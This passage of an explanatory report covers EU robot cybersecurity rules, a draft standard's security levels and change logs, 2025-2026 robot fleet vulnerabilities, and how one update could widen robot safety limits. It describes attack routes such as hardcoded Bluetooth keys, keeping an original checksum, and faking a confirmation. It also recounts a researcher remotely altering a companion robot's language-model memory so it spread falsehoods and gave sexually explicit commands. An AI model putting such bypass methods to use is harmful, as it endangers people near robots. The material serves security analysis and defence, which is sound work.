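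The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that whoever makes such a modification may count as the machine's manufacturer. That person or company may then have to reassess the machine as if it were new.

Here is how the definition would probably apply to some changes in a speed limit:

| Change | Planned by the manufacturer? | More risk? | Further protection needed? | Substantial modification? |
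|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician raises the limit within the manual's range, behind a suitable fence | Yes | No | No | No |
| The manufacturer raises the limit on all its robots in a planned update | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| The owner installs unofficial software for higher speeds and has to connect a light curtain to the safety controller | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A planned update is therefore never a substantial modification, however much it increases the risk. This makes sense if the manufacturer assessed the update before selling the robot. The regulation requires the original risk assessment to include foreseeable hazards from the way a learning machine is intended to evolve, and it counts digital changes that the manufacturer foresaw as part of the machine's lifetime.

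It makes less sense for a change the manufacturer thought of three years later. The definition does not specify when the manufacturer must have planned the change. An authority could argue that the manufacturer had not foreseen the change when it sold the robot, and the manufacturer could reply that it planned the update carefully before sending it.

### A draft standard with four levels

Manufacturers normally rely on standards to interpret general requirements such as "adequately protected". Once the Commission has listed a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard for protection against corruption will be EN 50742, from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC.

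CENELEC circulated the draft, prEN 50742, in December 2025 and collected comments until the end of February 2026. CENELEC aimed to publish the standard in October, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that a revised final draft was still in its final vote on 5 October. The rules below are from the December draft and may differ in the final standard.

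The manufacturer gives each safety function a *safety-related security level* (SRSL) based on how easily an attack could succeed and how badly it could injure someone. The manufacturer may not justify a lower level by arguing that its machines are unlikely to be attacked, because the draft treats that likelihood as unpredictable.

| Level | Intended for | Check on stored safety settings | Check on the origin of new software and settings |
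|---|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | Completely isolated safety systems | None | None |
| SRSL1 | Low attack potential | At start-up; a checksum is enough | None |
| SRSL2 | Moderate attack potential | At start-up and periodically; a checksum is enough | At installation, for example with a digital signature |
| SRSL3 | Significant or critical attack potential, such as an internet connection | At start-up and periodically, by cryptographic means | At installation, with a digital signature or an equivalent |

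At SRSL1 and above, people and devices must identify themselves and have authorization to make changes, and the machine must reject values outside defined limits. SRSL3 also requires secure boot and separate privileges for different users.

The origin check at SRSL2 would address the weakness that Chan and colleagues found in the UR3's update files. It might not have stopped IOActive's attack, which bypassed the normal settings screen and kept the original checksum. If the robot checked signatures only during normal file installation, a later checksum comparison would not have detected the change.

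Even SRSL3 may leave a gap, because its examples of cryptographic checks include plain hashes as well as keyed codes. An intruder who can replace the settings may also be able to replace a stored hash.

A manufacturer can also choose too low a level by underestimating the possible injury. A robot with a "significant" attack potential normally needs SRSL3, but SRSL2 may be enough if any injury would be reversible. For a robot's speed limit, the manufacturer should judge the injury that could happen with the limit removed, because an arm that can only cause bruises at 0.25 metres per second may break bones at 2 metres per second.

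The manufacturer can also lower the level by assuming a well-protected site. For instance, the draft lets it state that a connection is meant only for a trusted local network. This is reasonable if the customer has such a network, but the draft sets no duties for the customer.

Manufacturers that already work with IEC 62443 may instead follow selected requirements from that series, most of them at security level 2 of 4. Both routes are equally valid under the draft, although a robot connected to the internet could face stricter requirements under SRSL3. A careful manufacturer would do more than the minimum if its threat assessment showed a need.

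DGUV's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), a set of test principles published in July, already uses the December draft. A manufacturer has to submit a working machine or safety component, its threat assessment, and a list of all internal and external interfaces. The internal interfaces matter for robots because they include the connection between the main computer and the safety controller.

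A late standard can also affect who has to check a product. For some high-risk categories, manufacturers may certify their own products only if they fully apply listed standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a *notified body*, an independent, officially approved organization, has to examine the product. These categories include safety components and logic units, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A safety controller sold separately could therefore need outside examination.

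### What a change log has to record

The Machinery Regulation also requires a *tracing log*, a protected record of changes to safety software and safety settings. Under section 1.2.1(f), the log must cover interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold, and remain enabled for five years after each upload. Its only legal purpose is to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements.

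The text requires the log to be "enabled" for five years, which could mean either that the machine keeps recording or that the records stay available. prEN 50742 uses the stricter reading, which requires the machine to keep each record for at least five years. This needs little space, since one change a day at 100 bytes per record would fill about 180 kilobytes in five years.

Under the draft, the machine must automatically record changes to safety parameters and safety software, as well as changes to displays that could create a hazard. But the minimum content of a record is thin:

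| What an investigator might ask | Does the draft require the answer? |
|---|---|
| What kind of change was it? | Yes |
| When did it happen, or in what order? | Yes, by a time stamp or a running counter |
| Which configuration was in force afterwards? | Only an identifier, such as a CRC |
| What were the old and new limits? | No |
| Who made or approved the change? | No |
| Did anyone try and fail to make a change? | No |
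| Did anyone delete the log? | Yes |

A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording only the new CRC and that the safety configuration changed at 02:14. Somebody would need a saved copy of each configuration to find out that the speed limit rose from 0.6 to 2 metres per second. If the robot detects changes only by comparing CRCs, an intruder who makes the new settings produce the old CRC may leave no record.

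The draft requires the log to be protected against tampering and allows its deletion only by an authorized procedure. The log may be stored in the control system, in another component or on external storage. An intruder who takes over the main computer may be able to rewrite a log stored there.

Linking the records makes such tampering easier to detect. Each new record contains a hash of the one before it, so if someone changes record 5, the hash in record 6 no longer matches. An intruder could also recalculate every later hash, but this would change the latest one. The site can detect the change if it regularly copies the latest hash to a separate computer.

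A separate copy of the log also protects the site in a dispute with the manufacturer, whose software creates the log. If a manufacturer's update widened a limit, a log stored only on the robot would be weak evidence of what happened.

After an accident, a good log helps investigators find out when a limit changed and search for other robots that received the same configuration. But if an update arrives at two in the morning, people may start work beside the arm at six before anyone has read the log. A site could have its safety PLC block automatic mode after every new log entry until somebody has validated the change, although neither the regulation nor the draft requires this.

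### What the robot standard adds

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the safety of industrial robots. Its rules for setting safety parameters build on the older ones in ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, but manufacturers now have to consider intruders as well as mistakes.

The standard refers to IEC TS 63074 for guidance, a 2023 technical specification that connects machine safety with IEC 62443. Designers following the specification should consider how an intruder could exploit a weakness in a way that stops a safety function from working properly. The weakness may be in the safety control system or in another part of the machine, such as a robot's main computer. Stolen data and lost production are relevant only if they have this effect.

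Following ISO 10218 will not necessarily satisfy the Machinery Regulation. In April 2026, the European Commission was finishing a review of about 670 machinery standards to find which of the regulation's new requirements they did not cover. Participants at its expert meeting were particularly concerned about gaps in cybersecurity and AI.

### Security updates without new functions

A second EU law, the Council of the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), applies to most products that contain software and can connect to a network. Manufacturers must fix security flaws without delay, including through updates, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must supply security updates separately from updates that add or change functions.

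Separating security fixes from other updates would help a robot's owner. If the fix for a network flaw comes in the same package as a new AI model, the owner has to either keep the known flaw or accept a robot that may move differently. A separate fix can leave the model and the safety configuration unchanged. It may still require new validation if it changes the safety controller's software, as ABB's rules require. The words "where technically feasible" weaken the duty, because a manufacturer that delivers all its software as one file may argue that it cannot separate the fix.

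The act also requires products to protect their programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorized. This requirement applies to changes from any source, so it partly closes the gap in point (d) of the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer that widened the limits on a customer's robots without their agreement would seem to violate this requirement. But the customer might have agreed in advance, in a contract or by leaving automatic updates on. The act generally favours automatic security updates, although its introductory text makes an exception for industrial sites where they could disrupt operations.

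Manufacturers will therefore need a way to deliver software to robots for years after the sale. The law does not require them to use the same channel for safety parameters.

Car manufacturers face more specific rules under UN Regulation 156, which requires an approved system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any characteristic that the authorities approved and, if necessary, get the approval extended. If completing a remote update requires a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, the update may proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process. A comparable rule for robots would require a technician to test new limits before the robot resumed operation.

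### Did the 2026 amendments change the dates?

Several industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they argued that manufacturers would otherwise have to do much of the work twice, without finished standards. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, replying that the dangers of remote access had been known since the 2006 directive and that companies that had not yet prepared would not do so with more time.

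*Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery manufacturers, estimates the costs. The items in one example add up to €1.33 million, of which €1.2 million pays for six full-time staff over two years. The figures come from companies that wanted a delay, but their complaint about the missing standard was fair, because manufacturers had less than a year before the deadline and only a draft to work from.

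The Commission said in April 2026 that it did not expect to support a delay. An amendment followed in July, but it dealt with AI and left the starting date unchanged, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It largely exempts machinery from direct application of the EU's AI Act and instructs the Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation. The dates are now as follows:

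| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | Duty to report security flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery |

New robots will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on protecting safety settings almost eleven months before the duty to separate security updates takes effect.

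Robots already in use are largely outside these rules. The Machinery Regulation applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, and prEN 50742 excludes machinery installed before the standard's publication. A substantial modification could bring an older arm under the new law, but an ordinary planned update would not. A manufacturer may therefore spend years sending updates over one fleet channel to robots with very different legal protection.

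## 2025 and 2026: security faults that reached many robots at once

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers changed safety settings on one robot at a time. The faults disclosed in 2025 and 2026 were in something many robots shared, such as a secret key or a cloud service, so one mistake by a manufacturer could expose thousands of machines. Most of these machines were household robots, toys and walking robots, which are less likely than industrial arms to have a certified safety controller.

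### The same keys in several Unitree models

Unitree, a Chinese company, accounts for roughly a fifth of the world's humanoid robot sales, according to market figures in The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. Owners connect its robots to Wi-Fi through a Bluetooth setup process. In September 2025, researchers published UniPwn, a flaw in that process.

An attacker within radio range of a Unitree robot could take full control of it. Unitree had written the encryption keys for the setup process into the robots' software, the same weakness as the shared key in the UR3's update files. Recorded Future (2026), a security firm, lists the Go2, B2, G1, R1 and H1 as affected.

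Bluetooth's short range limits an attacker to nearby robots, unless each hijacked robot attacks the next. Recorded Future describes this kind of spread and warns that an attacker could control several robots at once. According to The Decoder, the US government later considered a self-spreading "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked robots under one person's control, to be a possible result of the flaw.

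IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. The fixes don't protect a robot until it installs them. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, complained that Unitree had ignored earlier reports and repeated attempts to contact it.

### A cloud service that released robots' keys

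In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed further flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. This time the weak point was a cloud service that let an owner recover a robot's secret key. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the service checked whether the requester had a valid Unitree account, but not whether they owned the robot. Giving each robot a separate key therefore offered little protection, because anyone with an account could obtain the keys.

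An attacker with another owner's key still had to be within Bluetooth range and use further flaws. This gave the attacker full control of the robot's cameras, speakers and the computer that runs its movement, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme showed that a hijacked G1 could pass the attack on, but he tested this on only two robots in one room.

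Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published his work. The Hacker News reports that his exact demonstration no longer works after this change, though the attack could still work for someone who already had a robot's key. On 1 September, Unitree released new robot software that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. He praised the company's quick response, which suggests it had become easier to deal with since the 2025 complaints.

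### Shark vacuums that could command each other

SharkNinja gave each of its connected Shark vacuums a digital certificate that identified it to Amazon's cloud service. A researcher known as tokay0 found that these certificates had such excessive permissions that one vacuum's certificate could be used to send commands to others.

In Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State calls the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication checks who is connecting, and authorization determines what they may do. The cloud service could identify each vacuum correctly, but its rules allowed one customer's vacuum to control another's.

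The researcher watched one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44%) belonged to vacuums whose replies indicated that they supported remote commands, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords*. Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that he tested control only on vacuums he had bought himself.

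He used a certificate from one vacuum to control another. On models with the necessary hardware, this gave him the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Each certificate worked only in its own cloud region, so none gave access to every Shark vacuum in the world. A robot manufacturer could divide its fleet similarly to limit a stolen credential to one group of robots.

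SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July 2026 by changing its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. There is no public evidence that criminals had used it.

### Altered behaviour on a desktop robot

Energize Lab makes the Eiliko, a small companion robot that connects to Wi-Fi and uses a large language model to talk to its owner. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Verge into the company's security. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently the whole active fleet. He could also see more than 31,000 profiles of children.

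Azdoufal also remotely altered the memory of a reporter's robot and how its language model responded. The robot then called the reporter by the wrong name and insisted that the Earth was flat. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked; for example, the robot advised the reporter not to get into a stranger's car.

Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to all the robots at once. He had access to data from the whole fleet, but the reported behaviour changes were on one robot, so his claim about a fleet-wide attack is an inference. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data.

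Of the four cases, this one is the closest to a harmful change through a fleet channel, because an outsider used the company's online service to alter how a robot's AI behaved. The changes affected what the robot remembered and said, but not its speed or force limits.

### How far the tests support the claims

| Fault | Robots exposed | What researchers tested | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree's built-in keys, 2025 | At least five models, within radio range | Takeover by radio | Mostly, according to Unitree |
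| Unitree's cloud service, 2026 | G1 EDU humanoids, within radio range | Spread between two robots | Ownership check added; new robot software not confirmed |
| Shark's certificates, 2026 | About 674,000 gave a relevant reply in one region | Control of a second vacuum | Yes |
| Energize Lab's service, 2026 | About 68,000 | Data access across the fleet; altered behaviour on one robot | Unclear |

The small number of robots in these tests is only weak evidence that a larger attack would fail. Researchers have good reason to test only their own robots, because taking over a stranger's could hurt somebody and is usually illegal. Robots of the same model also tend to run similar software, so a command that works on one will probably work on many others.

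An attack that reaches many robots might not reach all of them, because some will be switched off or have different software, and a manufacturer might notice a flood of unusual commands and block them. The Shark count is the number of vacuums that replied in a certain way, and it doesn't measure how many would have obeyed a harmful command.

The location of a fault also affects how quickly a manufacturer can fix it. SharkNinja could protect all its vacuums by changing the permissions in one cloud service. Keys written into a robot's software are harder to replace, because every robot needs an update and some owners will not install it.

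### A database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The profile *robotichackingcommunity* on CTFtime, a website for hacking competitions, describes the organizers as researchers from VicOne, a security company. VicOne has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such flaws, but the database contains only flaws that were already public.

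Its first analysis covers data up to 16 November. These are the figures for its 255 robot-specific records, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reports them:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could use the flaw over a network, without a login or any action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| There is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| The flaw could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's own judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

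For AI software, 90% of records had a confirmed fix. Robot manufacturers may be slower to fix flaws, or they may publish less about their fixes. Some of the remaining 128 robot records may describe flaws that have been fixed without confirmation. For instance, Unitree's September software may well block the attack on the G1 EDU, though the attack's discoverer has not confirmed this.

Other flaws seem to remain unfixed. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published three serious flaws in the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, and reported no solution. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal wireless network steer it without logging in.

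The percentages are shares of recorded flaws, not of robots. A flaw in a cloud service with 68,000 robots may count as one record, and so may a flaw in a machine that only a few laboratories own. The 65.5% is therefore not the share of robots that outsiders can attack, and "over a network" may mean only a factory's internal network.

In 2017, IOActive recommended encryption, authentication and secure default settings for robots. IOActive (2026) noted in April that none of three consumer robots in a newer study had any of these controls. The firm also warned that attackers now need less expertise, because anyone can run AI systems that contain much of it.

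### The US restrictions on foreign mobile robots

Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the US. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) barred new models of "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" from receiving it. A group of government agencies had decided the day before that such robots threatened national security, and the law required the FCC to act on that decision.

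The restriction covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls them remotely or autonomously. It includes humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse robots and many robot vacuums. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the definition of this software expressly includes AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

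The FCC's documents describe software updates as both a risk and a remedy. In passages the FCC quotes, the agencies warn that attackers could use a robot's network connection to "manipulate the data and physical operation" of the robot. Their decision also lists dependence on insecure over-the-air updates as a weakness, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the agencies cited as evidence the 2025 Unitree flaw and a flaw that exposed cameras, microphones and maps on thousands of home robots.

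The restriction would also have blocked security updates for foreign robots already on the market, because existing FCC rules prohibit even minor changes to listed equipment. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore suspends that prohibition until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that reduce harm to consumers. A manufacturer would struggle to describe a higher speed limit as reducing harm, but the waiver contains no specific rule about safety settings.

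A robot's country of manufacture is a poor guide to its security. The Decoder reports that companies seeking an exemption must state where they designed and built the robot and commit to US production, but don't have to answer any security questions. A vacuum built in the US could be allowed with the same excessive permissions as the Shark vacuums, while a well-protected foreign model would need an exemption.

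Supporters of the restriction can reply that good security against outsiders doesn't protect customers from the manufacturer. A company that controls its own signing keys can approve a harmful update, perhaps because its government orders it to. But whether the restriction applies depends on where a robot is built and what its parts cost, not on who owns the manufacturer. A foreign-owned company could therefore avoid the restriction by building robots in the US from mostly American parts, and still control their updates from abroad.

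Already authorized models can stay on the market, and people may keep using the robots they own, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The restriction also excludes fixed industrial arms, the robots most likely to have certified safety controllers.

### No known case of certified limits widened across a fleet

No one in these cases widened certified safety limits across a fleet. An outsider who can read a vacuum's camera or change a toy's conversation cannot necessarily raise a speed limit that a separate safety controller enforces. Laflamme came closer by taking control of a humanoid's movement computer, but the accounts of his work do not describe a change to certified limits.

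The closest record is an older public vulnerability entry, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020). It concerns a shared default password that let researchers replace the safety program on a MiR100 robot. The password gave them access to real safety equipment, but they did not change a whole fleet through a cloud service.

The lack of a public case is only slightly reassuring. A researcher can buy two vacuums for a few hundred dollars, but few can afford a fleet of industrial arms to test. A factory that discovered such an attack also might not announce it.

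## Whether one fleet update could widen limits on every robot

One update could widen the limits on every robot in a fleet if the robots accept new limits over the network and apply them without anyone on site, but not if their safety controllers accept new parameters only from a person at the machine. Both kinds of robot exist, as do several kinds in between, so the risk depends on where a robot stores its limits and who can change them.

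Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels. A manufacturer can also loosen limits itself, either by sending a wrong number by mistake or by deciding that its customers no longer need a limit.

### Four designs

In a *sealed* design, the main computer cannot write to the safety controller's parameters, so no fleet update can widen a limit, whoever signed it. The ABB arm that Quarta and colleagues attacked in 2017 came close to this design, because users could not program its safety board. An update can still make a sealed robot behave badly within its limits. For example, Gong and colleagues describe how a compromised cloud service could feed false information to a robot's AI model and so change its actions.

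A fully sealed board does not suit an arm with ten adjustable limits and a set of virtual walls, because the arm needs some way to receive new values, such as a separate port inside the cabinet or a write-protect jumper.

In a *locally confirmed* design, a new safety configuration may arrive over the network but takes effect only after somebody at the robot approves it. Universal Robots' arms work this way in normal use. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* lists commands that another computer can send to an arm, such as starting a program or releasing the brakes. One command loads an installation, the file with the arm's site-specific settings, but it fails if the file requires somebody to confirm the safety configuration. The interface can report that an arm is waiting for confirmation, but no listed command gives it.

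Universal Robots requires a person on site even for one upgrade that leaves every limit unchanged. Version 5.25 of its software reversed the signals that an arm exchanges with a safety PLC over PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety messages, so that signals once active when high are now active when low. The company tells customers that the upgrade modifies no safety parameters but changes the checksum, and that a certified safety officer must be present to authorize it with the safety password. An operator with 1,000 of these arms would need someone to authorize the upgrade at each arm's pendant.

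These rules apply to an arm whose own software is intact. IOActive replaced the safety configuration of an older model without using the pendant's editing screen. A confirmation button on a touchscreen also depends on the main computer, which draws it. If that computer only sends the safety controller a message that somebody pressed the button, a false update could send the same message. The manufacturer's manuals don't make clear whether the newer safety boards would accept it. A physical button wired directly to the safety controller would prevent a false confirmation, because software on the main computer cannot press it.

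In a *remotely writable* design, another computer can both send a new configuration and put it into effect. SICK, a German manufacturer of sensors and safety controllers, sells a program for copying configurations to many devices. According to SICK's *Safety Configuration Deployment* (2024), an engineer creates and verifies a configuration once, and the program transfers it to the safety controllers by USB or Ethernet. A company can also build the transfer into an automated process. SICK recommends the program for series production of mobile robots and for fleet management, and lists two safety controllers and two laser scanners as compatible.

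This makes sense on a production line, where identical robots need the same starting configuration and typing it in 1,000 times would introduce errors, but less so once the robots are at different sites. SICK's descriptions don't include a confirmation step at the device, though the devices may well ask for a password. The program also runs on Linux computers with ARM processors, which are often used as a robot's main computer, so the computer that sends the new limits could in principle be inside the robot.

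A Kollmorgen motor drive, which contains a module that monitors the motor's motion, accepts new safety software over a network. Kollmorgen's *SAFE.VERIFYFW* describes a command that supplies a username, a password and the new software's checksum. The software must then arrive within 30 seconds. The procedure includes no step for a person at the machine. But Kollmorgen says it signs its controllers' built-in software, so the drive may also check where a file came from.

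Universal Robots wants a safety officer at the arm to reverse the meaning of a signal, while Kollmorgen lets somebody with a password replace the program that enforces the limits. But a drive is only one component of a machine, and the machine's builder can add protections around it. There are also good reasons to update safety software. Kollmorgen says, for example, that version 3.0 of the same module's software extended its safety functions for linear motors.

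Anyone with the right permission and a connected computer can change the safety limits on ABB's arms remotely, since new limits take effect at the restart and the approval steps come later. ABB's lock gives some protection against a mass change. A site can have its robots reinstall their safety configuration from a software add-in whenever someone resets the system parameters. The add-in's version replaces an unlocked configuration, but ABB states that a locked one stays. ABB's software lets a site leave its robots unlocked with only a warning, and a site that does so is more exposed than its managers may realize.

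It is less clear whether one fleet update could widen limits on MiR's mobile robots. MiR (2023) told owners that they needed SICK's configuration program to apply a new safety configuration file, so the ordinary robot update evidently did not install it. MiR (2024) released one upgrade that contained a new safety configuration file, new battery firmware and improvements to the fleet server, though the robot may not install all of these by itself. But MiR also had to fix a fault in which a battery firmware update went ahead without warning, so an update can reach other controllers on board.

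MiR's *Optimizing robot traffic with efficient fleet management* advertises "fast and central configuration" of large fleets but does not specify whether this includes safety settings. For its newer fleet software, MiR lists a signed installation file, an audit log, and certificates that the robots and server use to identify each other. These features help keep unauthorized people out of the fleet channel, but they would not stop an authorized person from sending a bad safety configuration through it.

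In an *ordinary software* design, the limits are variables in the same software as the AI model, so the next release can change both. Many home robots and humanoids probably have this design, but their manufacturers seldom publish enough detail to be sure. Boston Dynamics, for instance, describes how customers use a remote system called Orbit to manage the missions of its four-legged robot Spot, but not where Spot's safety limits are or who can change them. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that software filters meant to keep humanoids from colliding with things guarantee safety only when the filters' settings suit the task and the surroundings.

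| Design | Could one update widen the limits on every robot? | Closest example | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | No | The safety board of the ABB arm from the 2017 study | – |
| Locally confirmed | Only with a person's approval at each robot | Universal Robots' arms | Whether a false update could fake the approval |
| Remotely writable | Yes, with the right password or key | SICK's safety controllers; ABB's arms on a suitable network | Whether MiR's fleet server can send safety configurations |
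| Ordinary software | Yes | Probably many home robots | Where Spot and most humanoids keep their limits |

A robot can also combine two designs, requiring local confirmation for a new speed limit but accepting new safety software remotely. That software could remove the confirmation requirement, so the robot is only as safe as one whose limits can be changed remotely.

### A wrong number and 1,000 robots

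Suppose a company has 1,000 robot arms at its customers' sites and somebody prepares a configuration that allows 2 metres per second where 0.2 was intended. If a technician at each arm has to approve the change, and each one independently overlooks the mistake 1% of the time, the wrong limit takes effect on about 10 arms:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The number of arms with the wrong limit varies by chance, usually between 4 and 16. If instead one person at head office approves the configuration for the whole fleet, with the same 1% error rate, the average is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that no arm gets the wrong limit and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

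Local approval therefore doesn't reduce the average number of wrong limits, but it makes a fleet-wide failure extremely unlikely. It also makes errors easier to find, because somebody who compares the arms can spot 10 that differ from the other 990, but not a mistake that all 1,000 share. An intruder makes a fleet-wide failure more likely under head-office approval, because they can steal the approver's key or deceive that person instead of waiting for a mistake. With local approval, they would have to deceive 1,000 technicians to affect every arm.

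The weak point in this argument is the word "independently". A technician who looks after 20 arms will probably make the same decision at each of them, so mistakes come 20 at a time. All the technicians may also read the same covering note from the manufacturer. If there is a 5% chance that the note persuades every one of them to approve without looking, the average rises to:

0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 59.5

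After the PROFIsafe upgrade, every affected Universal Robots arm shows a new checksum although its limits are the same. A safety officer who has approved twenty such harmless changes may not read the next one closely. The confirmation screen should therefore show the old and new limits side by side and clearly indicate when they are the same.

### Starting with 10 robots

A *staged rollout* sends an update to a small share of the fleet first and continues only after a review. If the rollout starts at 1%, the wrong limit reaches 10 of the 1,000 arms before anyone reviews it. The next stages might cover 100 arms, then 500, then all of them, with a review after each of the first three stages. The result depends heavily on how good the reviews are:

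| Arms with the wrong limit when the rollout ends | Chance if each review catches 90% of mistakes | Chance if each review catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 25% |
| 500 | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Average number of arms | 23.5 | 217.5 |

These figures assume that somebody has already sent out a wrong limit. They also treat each review as an independent chance to notice the mistake, which overstates the chance of catching it if the same team looks at the same graphs three times.

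Testing a new safety limit on a few arms first can miss a hazard, because the safe limit depends on the site. Suppose 950 of the arms are behind fences, where 2 metres per second is acceptable, and 50 are beside open workbenches. If the company picks the first 10 at random, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all of them are fenced. Reviewers would correctly find nothing wrong with those 10, and the rollout would continue to the 50 arms where the new limit could injure somebody. The company should either include every type of site in the first group or not send the same limit to all the arms.

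A file that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 shows what can happen when an update is not released in stages. It crashed Windows computers that ran the company's protection software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, which is less than 1% of all Windows machines and averages about 109,000 a minute over those 78 minutes.

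The file contained configuration data and no program code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it required the protection software to examine a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it, and the tests and several real releases caused no problems. The new file required a particular value, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The program that checked files before release missed the error because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

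CrowdStrike had treated settings as less risky than software. It released new versions of its protection software to its own staff first, then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release configuration files in stages, and customers could not delay them. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files too. Each release starts with a small test group, pauses before each wider group, and can be undone. Customers can now decide when and where the files arrive. A robot manufacturer that tests its AI models carefully but sends new settings to every robot at once would repeat CrowdStrike's earlier arrangement.

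A widened limit would be harder to notice than a crashed computer. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in little more than an hour, but a robot with a wider limit keeps working, perhaps faster than before. Its monitoring data may even look better, because a robot that is allowed to move faster or press harder triggers fewer safety stops. Universal Robots' arms raise an error after more than 50 protective stops of one type on one joint within eight hours, which would help to reveal a limit that is too tight, but no such alarm goes off when stops become rare. Reviewers of a robot rollout would have to compare the limits in force with the approved ones and repeat the physical speed test on some of the first arms.

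GeekWire reported that fixing each computer involved starting it in safe mode and deleting the file, which often meant that somebody had to go to the machine. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the Windows computers with CrowdStrike's software were online again. A wrong limit on a robot might be easier to reverse because the robot could still receive updates, unless the company had lost control of its fleet channel to an intruder.

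### When the manufacturer means it

Signatures and staged rollouts do little to stop a change the company wants to make. Two well-known cases involved no intruder and no malfunction.

DJI, a Chinese drone manufacturer, used to block many of its drones from flying into restricted areas. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its US flight apps would show these areas as "Enhanced Warning Zones" instead. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, a pilot now receives an alert and decides whether to continue, even near airports, power plants or the White House. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

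DJI had a reasonable case. It had introduced the blocks voluntarily in 2013, when there were few rules for drones, and it argued that aviation authorities now have official maps and better means of identifying drones in the air. It also held that the pilot bears the final responsibility. Newsshooter quotes the company as saying that the system was always "an educational – not an enforcement – tool" and that the warnings remain.

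A pilot had to connect the app to the internet and tap "Update" to get the change. The person giving this apparent local confirmation was the one the block had restrained, and people on the ground had no say. Similarly, a production manager who gains from a faster robot arm is a poor choice to approve its new speed limit, even if they are standing beside it.

A drone's map is a weak comparison for a robot's safety limits in other respects. The flight blocks were a voluntary feature, and no certified safety controller enforced them. US pilots still needed permission from the aviation authority to fly in these zones after the change. If an update turned a robot arm's speed limit into a warning, there would be no pilot to read it.

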